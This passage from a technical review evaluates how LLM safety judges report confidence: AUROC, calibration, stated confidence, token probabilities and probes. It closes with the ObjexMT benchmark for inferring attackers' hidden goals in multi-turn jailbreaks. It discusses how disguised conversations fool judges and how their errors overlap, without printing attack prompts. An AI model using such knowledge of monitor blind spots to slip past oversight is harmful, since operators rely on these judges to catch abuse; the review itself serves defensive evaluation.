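Traub and colleagues also object that AURC gives too much weight to errors in the most confident verdicts. Among 100 verdicts, an error in the most confident one adds 0.052 to AURC, and an error in the least confident adds 0.0001. Their alternative divides by the total number of cases at every threshold, so an error's weight falls steadily as confidence rank falls. On this measure, where lower is also better, judge A scores about 0.20 and judge B about 0.13. The new measure substantially changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of the six datasets tested. Some extra weight on confident errors may still be appropriate for jailbreaks, since staff are least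 likely to reread a "safe" verdict that is confidently wrong.

### Comparing right verdicts with wrong ones

Type-2 AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. "Type 2" means that the judgement being scored is the judge's rating of its own verdict, and AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name:

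AUROC = P(a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ P(they are tied)

The score is the chance that the judge is more confident in a randomly drawn right verdict than in a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 1 means the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly, 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all, and a score below 0.5 means the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

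Pairing each of judge B's 60 right verdicts with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and the lower in 75, and the remaining 750 are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,950 / 2,400, or 0.8125. For judge A, every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
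| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.3025 | 0.15 |
| Error rate at confidence 0.9 or above | no verdicts | 10% | 10% |
| AURC, ties in random order (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Type-2 AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |

Judge A scores better on the two measures that depend on the size of the confidence numbers, and judge B scores better on those that depend on their order. The better judge for an operator depends on whether the operator has labelled examples to recalibrate with. Suppose rereading a verdict costs 1 unit and always corrects any error, while an uncaught error costs 5. Rereading is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%, or confidence is below 0.8. An operator who takes the numbers at face value rereads all of judge A's verdicts, for 100 units, and none of judge B's, whose 40 errors cost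 200. After recalibrating judge B, the operator rereads the 50 verdicts now at 0.30 and misses 5 errors, for a total of 75 units.

Judge A is the safer choice for someone who can't check the numbers against labels, but judge B is better for someone who can.

AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, so a judge that is usually wrong can still score well if it reports higher confidence in its few right verdicts. AUROC can also reflect the mix of cases. Judge C, which reported 0.8 on short conversations and 0.4 on long ones, would have an AUROC of 0.71 over all 100 conversations but only 0.5 among the long ones. A high AUROC on a mixed test set is therefore poor evidence that a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones within any one kind of conversation.

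AUROC also tends to rise with the judge's ability at the task. In Servajean and Servajean's two-choice tests, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with ability across models and tasks. A judge that identifies harm accurately makes most of its errors on borderline cases, which are easy to mark as doubtful.

### Allowing for ability in two-way verdicts

Psychologists correct for ability with signal detection theory, which treats a two-way decision as a reading on a noisy scale. Suppose each conversation gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm. The evidence varies from case to case, following one bell curve for harmless conversations and another for harmful ones. The judge answers "unsafe" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the judge tells the two kinds apart:

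d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful conversations that the judge labels unsafe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it labels unsafe. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge that flags 84% of harmful conversations and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. In signal detection theory, if the judge becomes more cautious and needs less evidence of harm to label a conversation unsafe, both rates rise and d′ stays the same.

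An ideal observer reports higher confidence the farther the evidence is from the cutoff. For any d′, the theory predicts how often such an observer will give each confidence rating when its verdict is right and when it is wrong. Researchers find the d′ whose predictions best fit the judge's actual ratings and call this value meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the judge's actual d′ gives a ratio that measures metacognitive efficiency. If the judge above had a meta-d′ of 1.5, its ratio would be 0.75, meaning that its confidence would separate right verdicts from wrong ones only as well as the confidence of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5.

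In Servajean and Servajean's tests, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, and the correction reversed one comparison. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when rating the sentiment of sentences than Mistral had when deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. Much of DeepSeek's apparent advantage came from having the easier task.

This method suits judges that answer "safe" or "unsafe", or choose between answers A and B, but it needs a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences for each estimate, while jailbreak collections often hold only hundreds of conversations. The standard version also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work suggesting that the ratio isn't fully independent of ability or of the general level of confidence, although researchers had long believed it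 was.

Free-text verdicts have no hit rate or false-alarm rate, but researchers can still apply the method by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of case. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli used this approach in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew the result. The small differences between models in that version mostly reflected how much the widths of each model's curves differed.

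### Information for free-text verdicts

The second version of Cacioli's paper replaced the ratio with a measure that works for any kind of verdict:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct), the entropy of correctness, is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly chosen verdict is right. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the judge is right half the time. I(correct; confidence) is the average drop in that uncertainty from learning the judge's confidence. The score is 0 if confidence reveals nothing about correctness and 1 if it always shows whether the verdict is right.

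Judges A and B are both right 60% of the time, so the entropy of whether a verdict is right starts at 0.97 bits for each. For judge B, it falls to 0.47 bits when the reported confidence is 0.95, since 90% of those verdicts are right, and to 0.88 bits when the reported confidence is 0.85. The average is 0.68 bits, a drop of about 0.30, and dividing that drop by 0.97 gives a normalized information of 0.30. Judge A scores 0 because learning that it reported 0.60 doesn't change the entropy.

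Recalibrating judge B leaves its 0.30 unchanged because the measure depends only on how confidence levels relate to correctness, not on their numerical values. For the same reason, a judge that was reliably more confident in its wrong verdicts would also score well, so researchers should check that AUROC is above 0.5. Small samples inflate the estimate, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the information that appeared by chance.

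Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how often the judge is right, but not for how hard its errors are to spot, so normalized information is a weaker correction than the meta-d′ ratio. In Cacioli's data, normalized information ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

### A ranking that came from the labels

Cacioli tested four small open models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. It answered them at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, for a total of 224,000 answers across the four models. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, so it didn't test stated confidence. A program marked an answer right if it matched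 or nearly matched one on a list of accepted answers.

The second version of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, a finding Cacioli later withdrew. Mistral answered 42.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and had a normalized information of 0.328, while Gemma answered 60.0% correctly and had 0.143. This pattern reversed the finding of the first version, which used the unsuitable meta-d′ ratio.

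The third version attributed the link largely to the marking program's errors on long answers, which affected some models far more than others. With corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and information went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, the −0.80 is weak evidence of a link.

The change came mainly from Mistral, whose information fell by more than a third in each of the four subjects that both versions report. In history and politics, for example, it fell from 0.308 to 0.192. No other model's figure moved by more than 0.024 in any of these subjects. Mistral's confidence had seemed outstandingly informative largely because of the marking.

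Cacioli had registered the analysis plan in advance, reported confidence intervals and compared the results with shuffled data, but none of these precautions could have exposed the fault because they all relied on the same labels. A companion study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), had included a human check of 1,200 markings, which found that the program missed 30.1% of matches. The paper argued that these misses would not affect the order of the conditions, because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument is reasonable when comparing one model with itself, but it fails when comparing models that differ in wordiness.

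Several findings still held. Information differed between models by a factor of about two, and Gemma's was the lowest on both sets of questions. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in all four models but barely changed the information in three of them. Across the four models, more information was still associated with a larger gain in accuracy when Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the basic Llama model but only from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma.

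Even the corrected labels contain errors. Human checkers found that 18.4% of the answers still marked wrong were right, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli therefore advises against relying on small differences in the ranking.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result that explains such findings. Labelling errors that are unrelated to confidence add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour one confidence method over another. If the errors are related to confidence, they bias the score, and more data doesn't remove the bias.

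A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A judge states the user's goal briefly in 50 conversations, with a confidence of 0.65, and at length in another 50, with a confidence of 0.55. It is right 30 times in each group, so its confidence doesn't help predict when it is wrong, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the scorer wrongly rejects ten of the right statements among the long ones, the AUROC rises to 0.60, and the judge seems somewhat able to tell when it is wrong. It also seems overconfident by 0.10 on average, although its average confidence equals its true accuracy. If the scorer wrongly rejects five right statements in each group, the AUROC stays at 0.5.

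Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested eight confidence methods on four question-answering datasets, using seven scorers to decide whether each answer was right. The ranking of the methods changed with the scorer. Treating long answers as doubtful did about as well as more sophisticated methods when the scorer compared wording, but came last when a language model marked the answers. Language-model scorers also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them if researchers first check them against human judgements. They also warn against using the same model to produce both the confidence and the marks, because its mistakes in the two could coincide.

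The warning applies to judges that state a user's goal in free text, since a second model is often needed to mark their verdicts. Statistics that require no labels do not solve this problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point lists, and computed a standard measure of internal consistency from its verdicts. The measure reflected the test material far more than the judge. It came to 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from error-free labels. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

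Labels are therefore unavoidable, and knowing their overall accuracy is not enough to trust an AUROC. Researchers who check a sample by hand should compare the labelling errors among high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts, because a difference can make a judge's self-knowledge look better or worse than it is.

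## Where a judge's confidence comes from

A confidence number can come from the judge's own statement, the probabilities behind its verdict, agreement among several verdicts, the judge's internal activations, or the reasoning it wrote. The choice of source matters because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

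### Stated confidence

To get a stated confidence, the operator adds a line to the judge's prompt asking for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any model that returns text and costs almost nothing. But the result also depends on which numbers the model tends to produce.

Those habits are strong. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions about general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. The reports still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with a type-2 AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model. GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency, measured with the kind of ratio that Cacioli tried and abandoned, rose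 from 0.92 to 0.95.

When a model reports only a few different confidence values, an operator has few choices of where to set a threshold. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label sentences as positive or negative, and the model reported only eight different confidence values. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, an operator had to reject 39.7%, because the model reported no confidence values that would allow a threshold between those two.

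*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, with 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer scored 0.105.

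Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. That baseline is too strict for models that are right more often than a guesser but still make many mistakes. A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by reporting its own accuracy as its confidence every time. Of the five, only Flash-Lite did much worse than this baseline (0.367 against 0.247). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about level with theirs, and the other two did better. Of the two leading models, Opus 4.6 beat its baseline by more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.079 against 0.040), although Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate.

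Some of this success may come from recognizing the type of question. A question about a kiosk in Madrid is plainly unanswerable, but a well-disguised jailbreak has no obvious sign that it is difficult to judge.

On judging tasks, stated confidence tends to be too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence. Qwen3-235B was right on 77% of the pairs and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.12. GPT-4o was right on 50%, no better than chance, with an ECE of 0.39. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20%, with an ECE of 0.74. Because 20% is far below chance, the scoring probably counted some replies as wrong for reasons other than picking the wrong answer, so the figures may exaggerate the weakest judges' overconfidence.

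Tian and colleagues also propose a new measure, the TH-Score. It covers only verdicts with extreme confidence, by default above 90 or below 10 out of 100:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are right, and percentage is their share of all the judge's verdicts. A judge scores well if it is often very confident and usually right when it is. But the score doesn't test whether the judge is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. A judge that reports a confidence of 95 every time and is right 90% of the time gets about 49 out of a possible 65, although its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The published scores also contain errors. One table lists the top score, 17.52, for Qwen3-235B and another lists it for DeepSeek-R1, and the printed formula gives about twice that number.

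### Probabilities of the verdict's tokens

Token probabilities are the probabilities a judge gives to its possible verdict words, such as "A" and "B". An operator can turn them into a confidence, as with a guard model. This needs no extra text from the judge, but the provider has to return the probabilities, and many don't. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude and that Google stopped with Gemini 3.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

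The probabilities of a judge's verdict words, where available, are often close to 1 for every verdict. This is because the judge's written reasoning almost completely determines the verdict word that follows, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against evidence, write an analysis and return a yes or no in a fixed format. The probability of the verdict word was above 0.999 in at least 99% of cases.

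The tiny differences that remained were useless or misleading. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.51 on scientific claims, 0.52 on general claims and 0.37 on news summaries. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, scored between 0.33 and 0.49 on the general claims and the summaries, so their token probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. An operator who reread the Qwen verdicts with the lowest probabilities would have found fewer errors than one who reread verdicts at random.

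Token probabilities did better on data from Indeed, the job-search company where Qi and colleagues work. GPT-4.1-mini checked generated texts about job applicants against several criteria. Its token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did on three of the four criteria for which the paper reports both. Their highest AUROC on those three criteria, 0.91, is based on only about six wrong verdicts.

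### The dispute over which of the two is better

Researchers have compared these two sources for years, with conflicting results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models can give calibrated confidence with the right prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. Other studies favoured token probabilities, which, according to Hsiao, became the standard recommendation for judges.

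Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date for the strongest commercial models when they are given a good prompt. The recommended prompt asks for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and describes what each range means. It also includes a warning that the judge has "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding.

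Hsiao tested the additions on ten models, using 2,700 examples in which the judge had to decide whether a source supported a claim. Calibration error fell for all ten, from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The additions lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true and on false cases) by 1.8 percentage points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 for the five newer ones. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", but it includes models released as late as mid-2025.

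The warning also told the judge that it was especially overconfident when answering "false". An operator would need labelled examples to know whether the judge is overconfident in the same direction on a different task. When judging jailbreaks, the more harmful error may be a confident but wrong "safe".

Hsiao's direct comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities is narrower. It covers four GPT models scoring news summaries, and it measures how well each score matches expert ratings and how much that match weakens on more subjective qualities. The match weakened more with stated confidence than with token probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These results don't show which method is better at exposing wrong verdicts. The prompts also differed, with models giving a rating on a scale for the token method and a verdict with a confidence for the other.

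Tian and colleagues compared the sources of confidence on the same pairs of answers. Their results cast doubt on the idea that stated confidence became better calibrated than token probabilities only recently. The table gives the ECE of six of their judges, with a dash where they report no token probabilities.

| Judge | Stated | Token probabilities | Agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
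| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | – | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | – | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for six of the eight judges that had both measures. Those six included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which belong to Hsiao's older group.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a larger gap on 490 pairs of chatbot replies. The average calibration error was 0.12 when the judge stated the probability that reply A was better, and 0.27 when that probability came from its token probabilities. In the group where the token probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities were also too high in one group, where they averaged 0.69 but A was better 46% of the time.

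These results concern calibration, which an operator with labels can repair. The evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence or token probabilities better separate right answers from wrong ones. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests on four classification tasks, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.66 and token probabilities 0.62. Token probabilities scored slightly higher on a measure of accuracy as the least confident answers are removed, but only when the calculation allowed for the small number of stated values. Stated confidence scored higher with the more usual calculation.

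*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed that whether token probability outperforms stated confidence can depend on the text that precedes the answer when its probability is computed. Kim and Kang took five open models' answers to questions from four datasets, kept those answers and the models' stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so it scored higher than token probability only with the bare question. Most of the rise in token probability's AUROC came from the instructions in the original prompt.

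An operator should therefore read token probabilities from the run in which the judge gave its verdict. That is not enough, since Qi and colleagues took the probabilities from the judge's own output and still got poor results. Their results may differ from Kim and Kang's because their judges wrote an analysis first, while Kim and Kang's models gave short answers directly, but neither experiment tested this.

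Stated confidence and token probabilities also contain partly different information. According to Hsiao, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides evidence from open models which suggests that stated confidence does more than repeat the token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues combined the two by averaging the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model is about equally likely to write 85 or 95, the result falls in between. This raised the AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.67, but it replaced about ten distinct values with hundreds or thousands. In the example with positive and negative sentences, an operator could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. The method still needs a provider that returns token probabilities.

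If a judge returns only text, without token probabilities, asking for its confidence with a tested prompt is a reasonable default. If both stated confidence and token probabilities are available, the operator should compare them on labelled examples from the intended task.

### Agreement among verdicts

Confidence can also come from asking the judge more than once. Tian and colleagues showed the same judge each pair ten times, with a setting that made its replies vary, and took the majority verdict. If eight of the ten replies gave that verdict, the confidence was 0.8. This method needs only the judge's text output, but it takes ten times as many calls.

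When confidence is measured by agreement across repeated judgements, a judge that misreads a case the same way every time gets a confidence of 1. This happened often enough that agreement was worse calibrated than stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges. Agreement was better calibrated for the other five, including DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models derived from it.

A panel of different judges is only a partial remedy, because judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and found that errors overlapped even more among the most accurate judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would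 be expected if their errors were independent.

Judges' errors may overlap most where a second opinion would be most useful. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the 84 most confident errors of a specialized judging model. On 73 of them, the median score of three general-purpose judges was the same wrong answer. If a disguise fools one judge, it may well fool others, and their agreement would then add false confidence.

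In Tian and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Fuser, another model, the fuser, reads the question, the two answers, and every judge's verdict, confidence and explanation, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86% and ECE 0.06, compared with 80% and 0.11 for a simple majority vote. This fuser overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12.

Only four of the 12 models tried as fusers beat the majority vote on accuracy, and the same four beat it on ECE. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, which lowered accuracy to 50%. The best fuser's margin probably includes some luck, because Tian and colleagues compared the fusers on the same 350 pairs. An operator would have to test a fuser before relying on it, and pay for the whole panel plus one more model.

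### Probes on the judge's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes for eight open judges in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. They had each judge compare pairs of answers with known labels and recorded its activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer. They then fitted a linear formula that turns the activations into a probability that the verdict is right, choosing the weights that gave the lowest Brier score. The judges also had to express any uncertainty in words before the verdict, so a probe could detect hedging as well.

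A trained probe takes almost no extra compute to run. But it needs labelled verdicts to train on and access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. If the developer retrains the judge, the probe may need retraining too.

Radharapu and colleagues tested the probes on two collections that they hadn't used for training. For the six judges with a standard architecture, the ECE ranges were:

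| Test set | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (harder) | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| RewardBench (easier) | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges on JudgeBench and worse for all six on RewardBench. On RewardBench, the judges were right more often than the probes predicted, so their high stated confidence happened to be appropriate. Radharapu and colleagues argue that the probes' caution is an advantage in medicine, law and other fields where a confident mistake has serious consequences.

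That advantage depends on the new cases being easier for the judge than the training cases. A probe learns roughly how often the judge is right on the probe's training data. If the judge is wrong more often on new jailbreaks, the probe should be overconfident on them.

The calibration comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled verdicts, while the stated numbers were not adjusted using any labels. Recalibrating the stated numbers on the same labels would have been a fairer test. Recalibration of this kind usually leaves AUROC unchanged, and on that measure the probes' lead almost disappears. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and stated confidence scored between 0.47 and 0.69. The probes were ahead for six of the seven judges, but usually by less than 0.02. They therefore mostly improved the overall level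 of confidence and added little information about which verdicts were wrong.

### The judge's written reasoning

VERDI looks for signs of error in the analysis a judge has already written. The judge splits a text into separate claims, checks each against the evidence, and combines the results into a verdict. A program then calculates three main quantities:

- the share of reasoning steps whose conclusions agree with the verdict
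- how one-sided the results for the separate claims are
- how much of the quoted evidence really appears in the source

The program also uses simple features such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words. A formula fitted to labelled examples turns all of these into a confidence score. This method needs no token probabilities or second call to the judge, but the judge's reasoning has to be visible.

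With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general claims and 0.91 on scientific claims. With the three Qwen judges, it scored between 0.56 and 0.70, always higher than their token probabilities. Part of that lead comes from wrongly treating a high token probability as a sign that the judgement is correct. For the largest Qwen judge on news summaries, treating it as a sign of error would have given an AUROC of 0.675, better than VERDI's 0.637. An operator would need labelled examples to discover this, but VERDI needs them too.

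On Indeed's data, the simple features alone reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the three main quantities. On general claims, the main quantities were slightly better. A formula fitted to Indeed's data scored only 0.52 on news summaries, so an operator can't assume that a formula fitted to one kind of text will work on another.

VERDI fails when a judge's reasoning is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the errors on general claims, at least 80% of the steps in the judge's analysis agreed with the verdict. A judge that misses what a disguised conversation is really about could easily produce such an analysis. In the surprise-party example, the chairs and the cake both support "host a dinner", and a judge that overlooks the other clues would see nothing that contradicts that reading.

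The measure of agreement could also lower confidence in a correct verdict. One harmful message can justify calling a conversation unsafe even if the other nine are innocent, but a judge that checked the messages one by one would have nine steps pointing to "safe" and one to "unsafe". Qi and colleagues designed VERDI for checking claims against evidence, so anyone using it on jailbreaks would have to change how it combines the steps.

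### Evidence from jailbreaks

None of the experiments described so far in this section used adversarial conversations. JudgeBench contains errors that are hard to spot, and RewardBench includes some safety questions, but neither tests a judge on an attacker's attempt to hide a goal over several messages.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports a small check on real jailbreak attempts. An automatic classifier labelled the replies of 12 chatbots, and the researchers rechecked a tenth of the labels. The classifier's average confidence on each chatbot's replies correlated at only 0.31 with its agreement with the recheck, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that confidence does not indicate when labels are unreliable.

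That conclusion is too strong for 12 data points, each based on about 80 replies. The comparison also uses averages for whole chatbots, so it can't show whether the classifier was less confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones on a single chatbot's replies. An operator would need to know that to choose which verdicts to reread.

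## Can a judge recover an attacker's hidden goal?

ObjexMT tests whether AI judges can work out what the attacker wanted in a jailbreak spread over several messages. Kim and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Six models released that year each read 2,817 conversations and stated the attacker's goal in one sentence. By the benchmark's own marking, the best model got 61% right and the worst 47%. Somewhat lenient marking inflated these scores, though some conversations may not contain enough information to identify the goal, which would lower them.

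### Stating a goal and detecting harm

All six models received the same instructions. They had to strip away role-play and other disguises, identify the attacker's goal, and write it as a single command. If there seemed to be several goals, they had to choose the one on which the messages converged. If the goal was unclear, they had to pick the most plausible one and could not answer that it was too vague to tell. Each model had one try per conversation.

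Recovering an attacker's hidden goal is a different task from recognizing harm. A yes/no judge can correctly flag a conversation because the topic is sensitive or the user seems evasive, without identifying the user's goal. To state the goal, a judge has to combine the messages and choose among the many goals that would fit some of them. In the surprise-party conversation, a judge might correctly infer from the hidden calendar entry and the invented errand that the user was hiding something, but wrongly conclude that the user was planning to move out in secret.

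In ObjexMT, a judge that names the right kind of harm but the wrong target fails the item, even though it would have been right to flag the conversation. So a judge that scores 24% would not necessarily have let the other 76% of attacks through.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, found a similar gap in chatbots' own replies. They gave six chatbots 105 harmful tasks in several disguised forms. They recorded whether each reply gave harmful help and whether it showed that the chatbot had recovered the task and was responding to it. GPT-4o gave harmful help in 2.9% of cases under each of two disguises, but it had recovered the task in 96.2% of cases under one and only 15.2% under the other. Under the first disguise it mostly understood the task and declined, while under the second it mostly never engaged with the task.

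A judge doesn't need to infer the goal when testers stage the attack, because the testers know the goal and can tell the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this wherever possible. A company monitoring its own users can't tell the judge an attacker's goal, so ObjexMT is closer to that situation.

### How GPT-4.1 marked the answers

GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the dataset's base objective, without seeing the conversation, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. It also labelled each pair as an exact match or as having high, moderate or low similarity. "High" meant the same general goal with minor differences, and "moderate" meant related goals that clearly differed in scope, method or target.

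The marking instructions treat extra detail more leniently than missing detail. Suppose the reference label is "Plan a surprise party for a flatmate". The answer "Plan a surprise birthday party for a flatmate on Friday evening" counts as an exact match, because it only adds details to the same goal. "Host a dinner for friends" is related but has a different purpose, so it would probably be moderate. "Plan a party" could be high or moderate, depending on how much the surprise matters. A judge that guesses at specifics therefore risks less than one that stays general, if it gets the core of the goal right.

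To decide how similar two sentences had to be to count as a match, Kim and colleagues had human experts sort 300 pairs of sentences into the same four categories. They counted "exact" and "high" as correct and the other two as wrong, then chose the cutoff on GPT-4.1's score that gave the highest F1 against the experts' decisions. F1 combines precision, the share of answers passing the cutoff that the experts also judged correct, and recall, the share of the experts' correct answers that passed. The chosen cutoff was 0.66, with a precision of 0.824, a recall of 0.970 and an F1 of 0.891. They then counted any answer scoring 0.66 or more as correct for every model and dataset.

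### Accuracy by model and by dataset

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest accuracy at 0.612. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.603 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.599, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.54, GPT-4.1 about 0.49 and Qwen3-235B 0.474. All six are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

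The differences between datasets were much larger:

| Dataset | Who wrote the attacker's messages | Conversations | Average accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | Human red-teamers | 537 | 80.9% |
| SafeMTData 1K | A language model | 1,680 | 57.0% |
| SafeMTData Attack600 | A language model | 600 | 24.3% |

The difference in scores between the easiest and hardest datasets is about four times the difference between the best and worst models. A judge's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of datasets, and SafeMTData 1K makes up 60% of the benchmark.

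Kim and colleagues also list 0.34, 0.60 and 0.82 as the average accuracies on Attack600, 1K and MHJ, which conflicts with the table. Those numbers are probably average similarity scores, because the standard deviations beside them, 0.25 to 0.32, are too small for marks that can only be 0 or 1.

The high scores on MHJ may be partly due to how Li and colleagues selected its conversations. They kept only successful attacks, and for the HarmBench requests a human reviewer and then a classifier had to confirm that the chatbot had answered the original harmful request. The messages must therefore have come close enough to that request to get it answered. Some barely hide it, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, a 2026 test of jailbreak detectors, excluded 51 of the 537 rows because each came down to a single explicit request. But those rows can't explain the gap. Even if every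 model got all 51 right, excluding them would lower the MHJ average only from 80.9% to about 79%.

HarmBench's list of harmful requests has been public since 2024, so a model could have matched a vague conversation to a request it had seen in training. If that happened, it didn't help much, because Attack600 comes entirely from that list and has the lowest scores.

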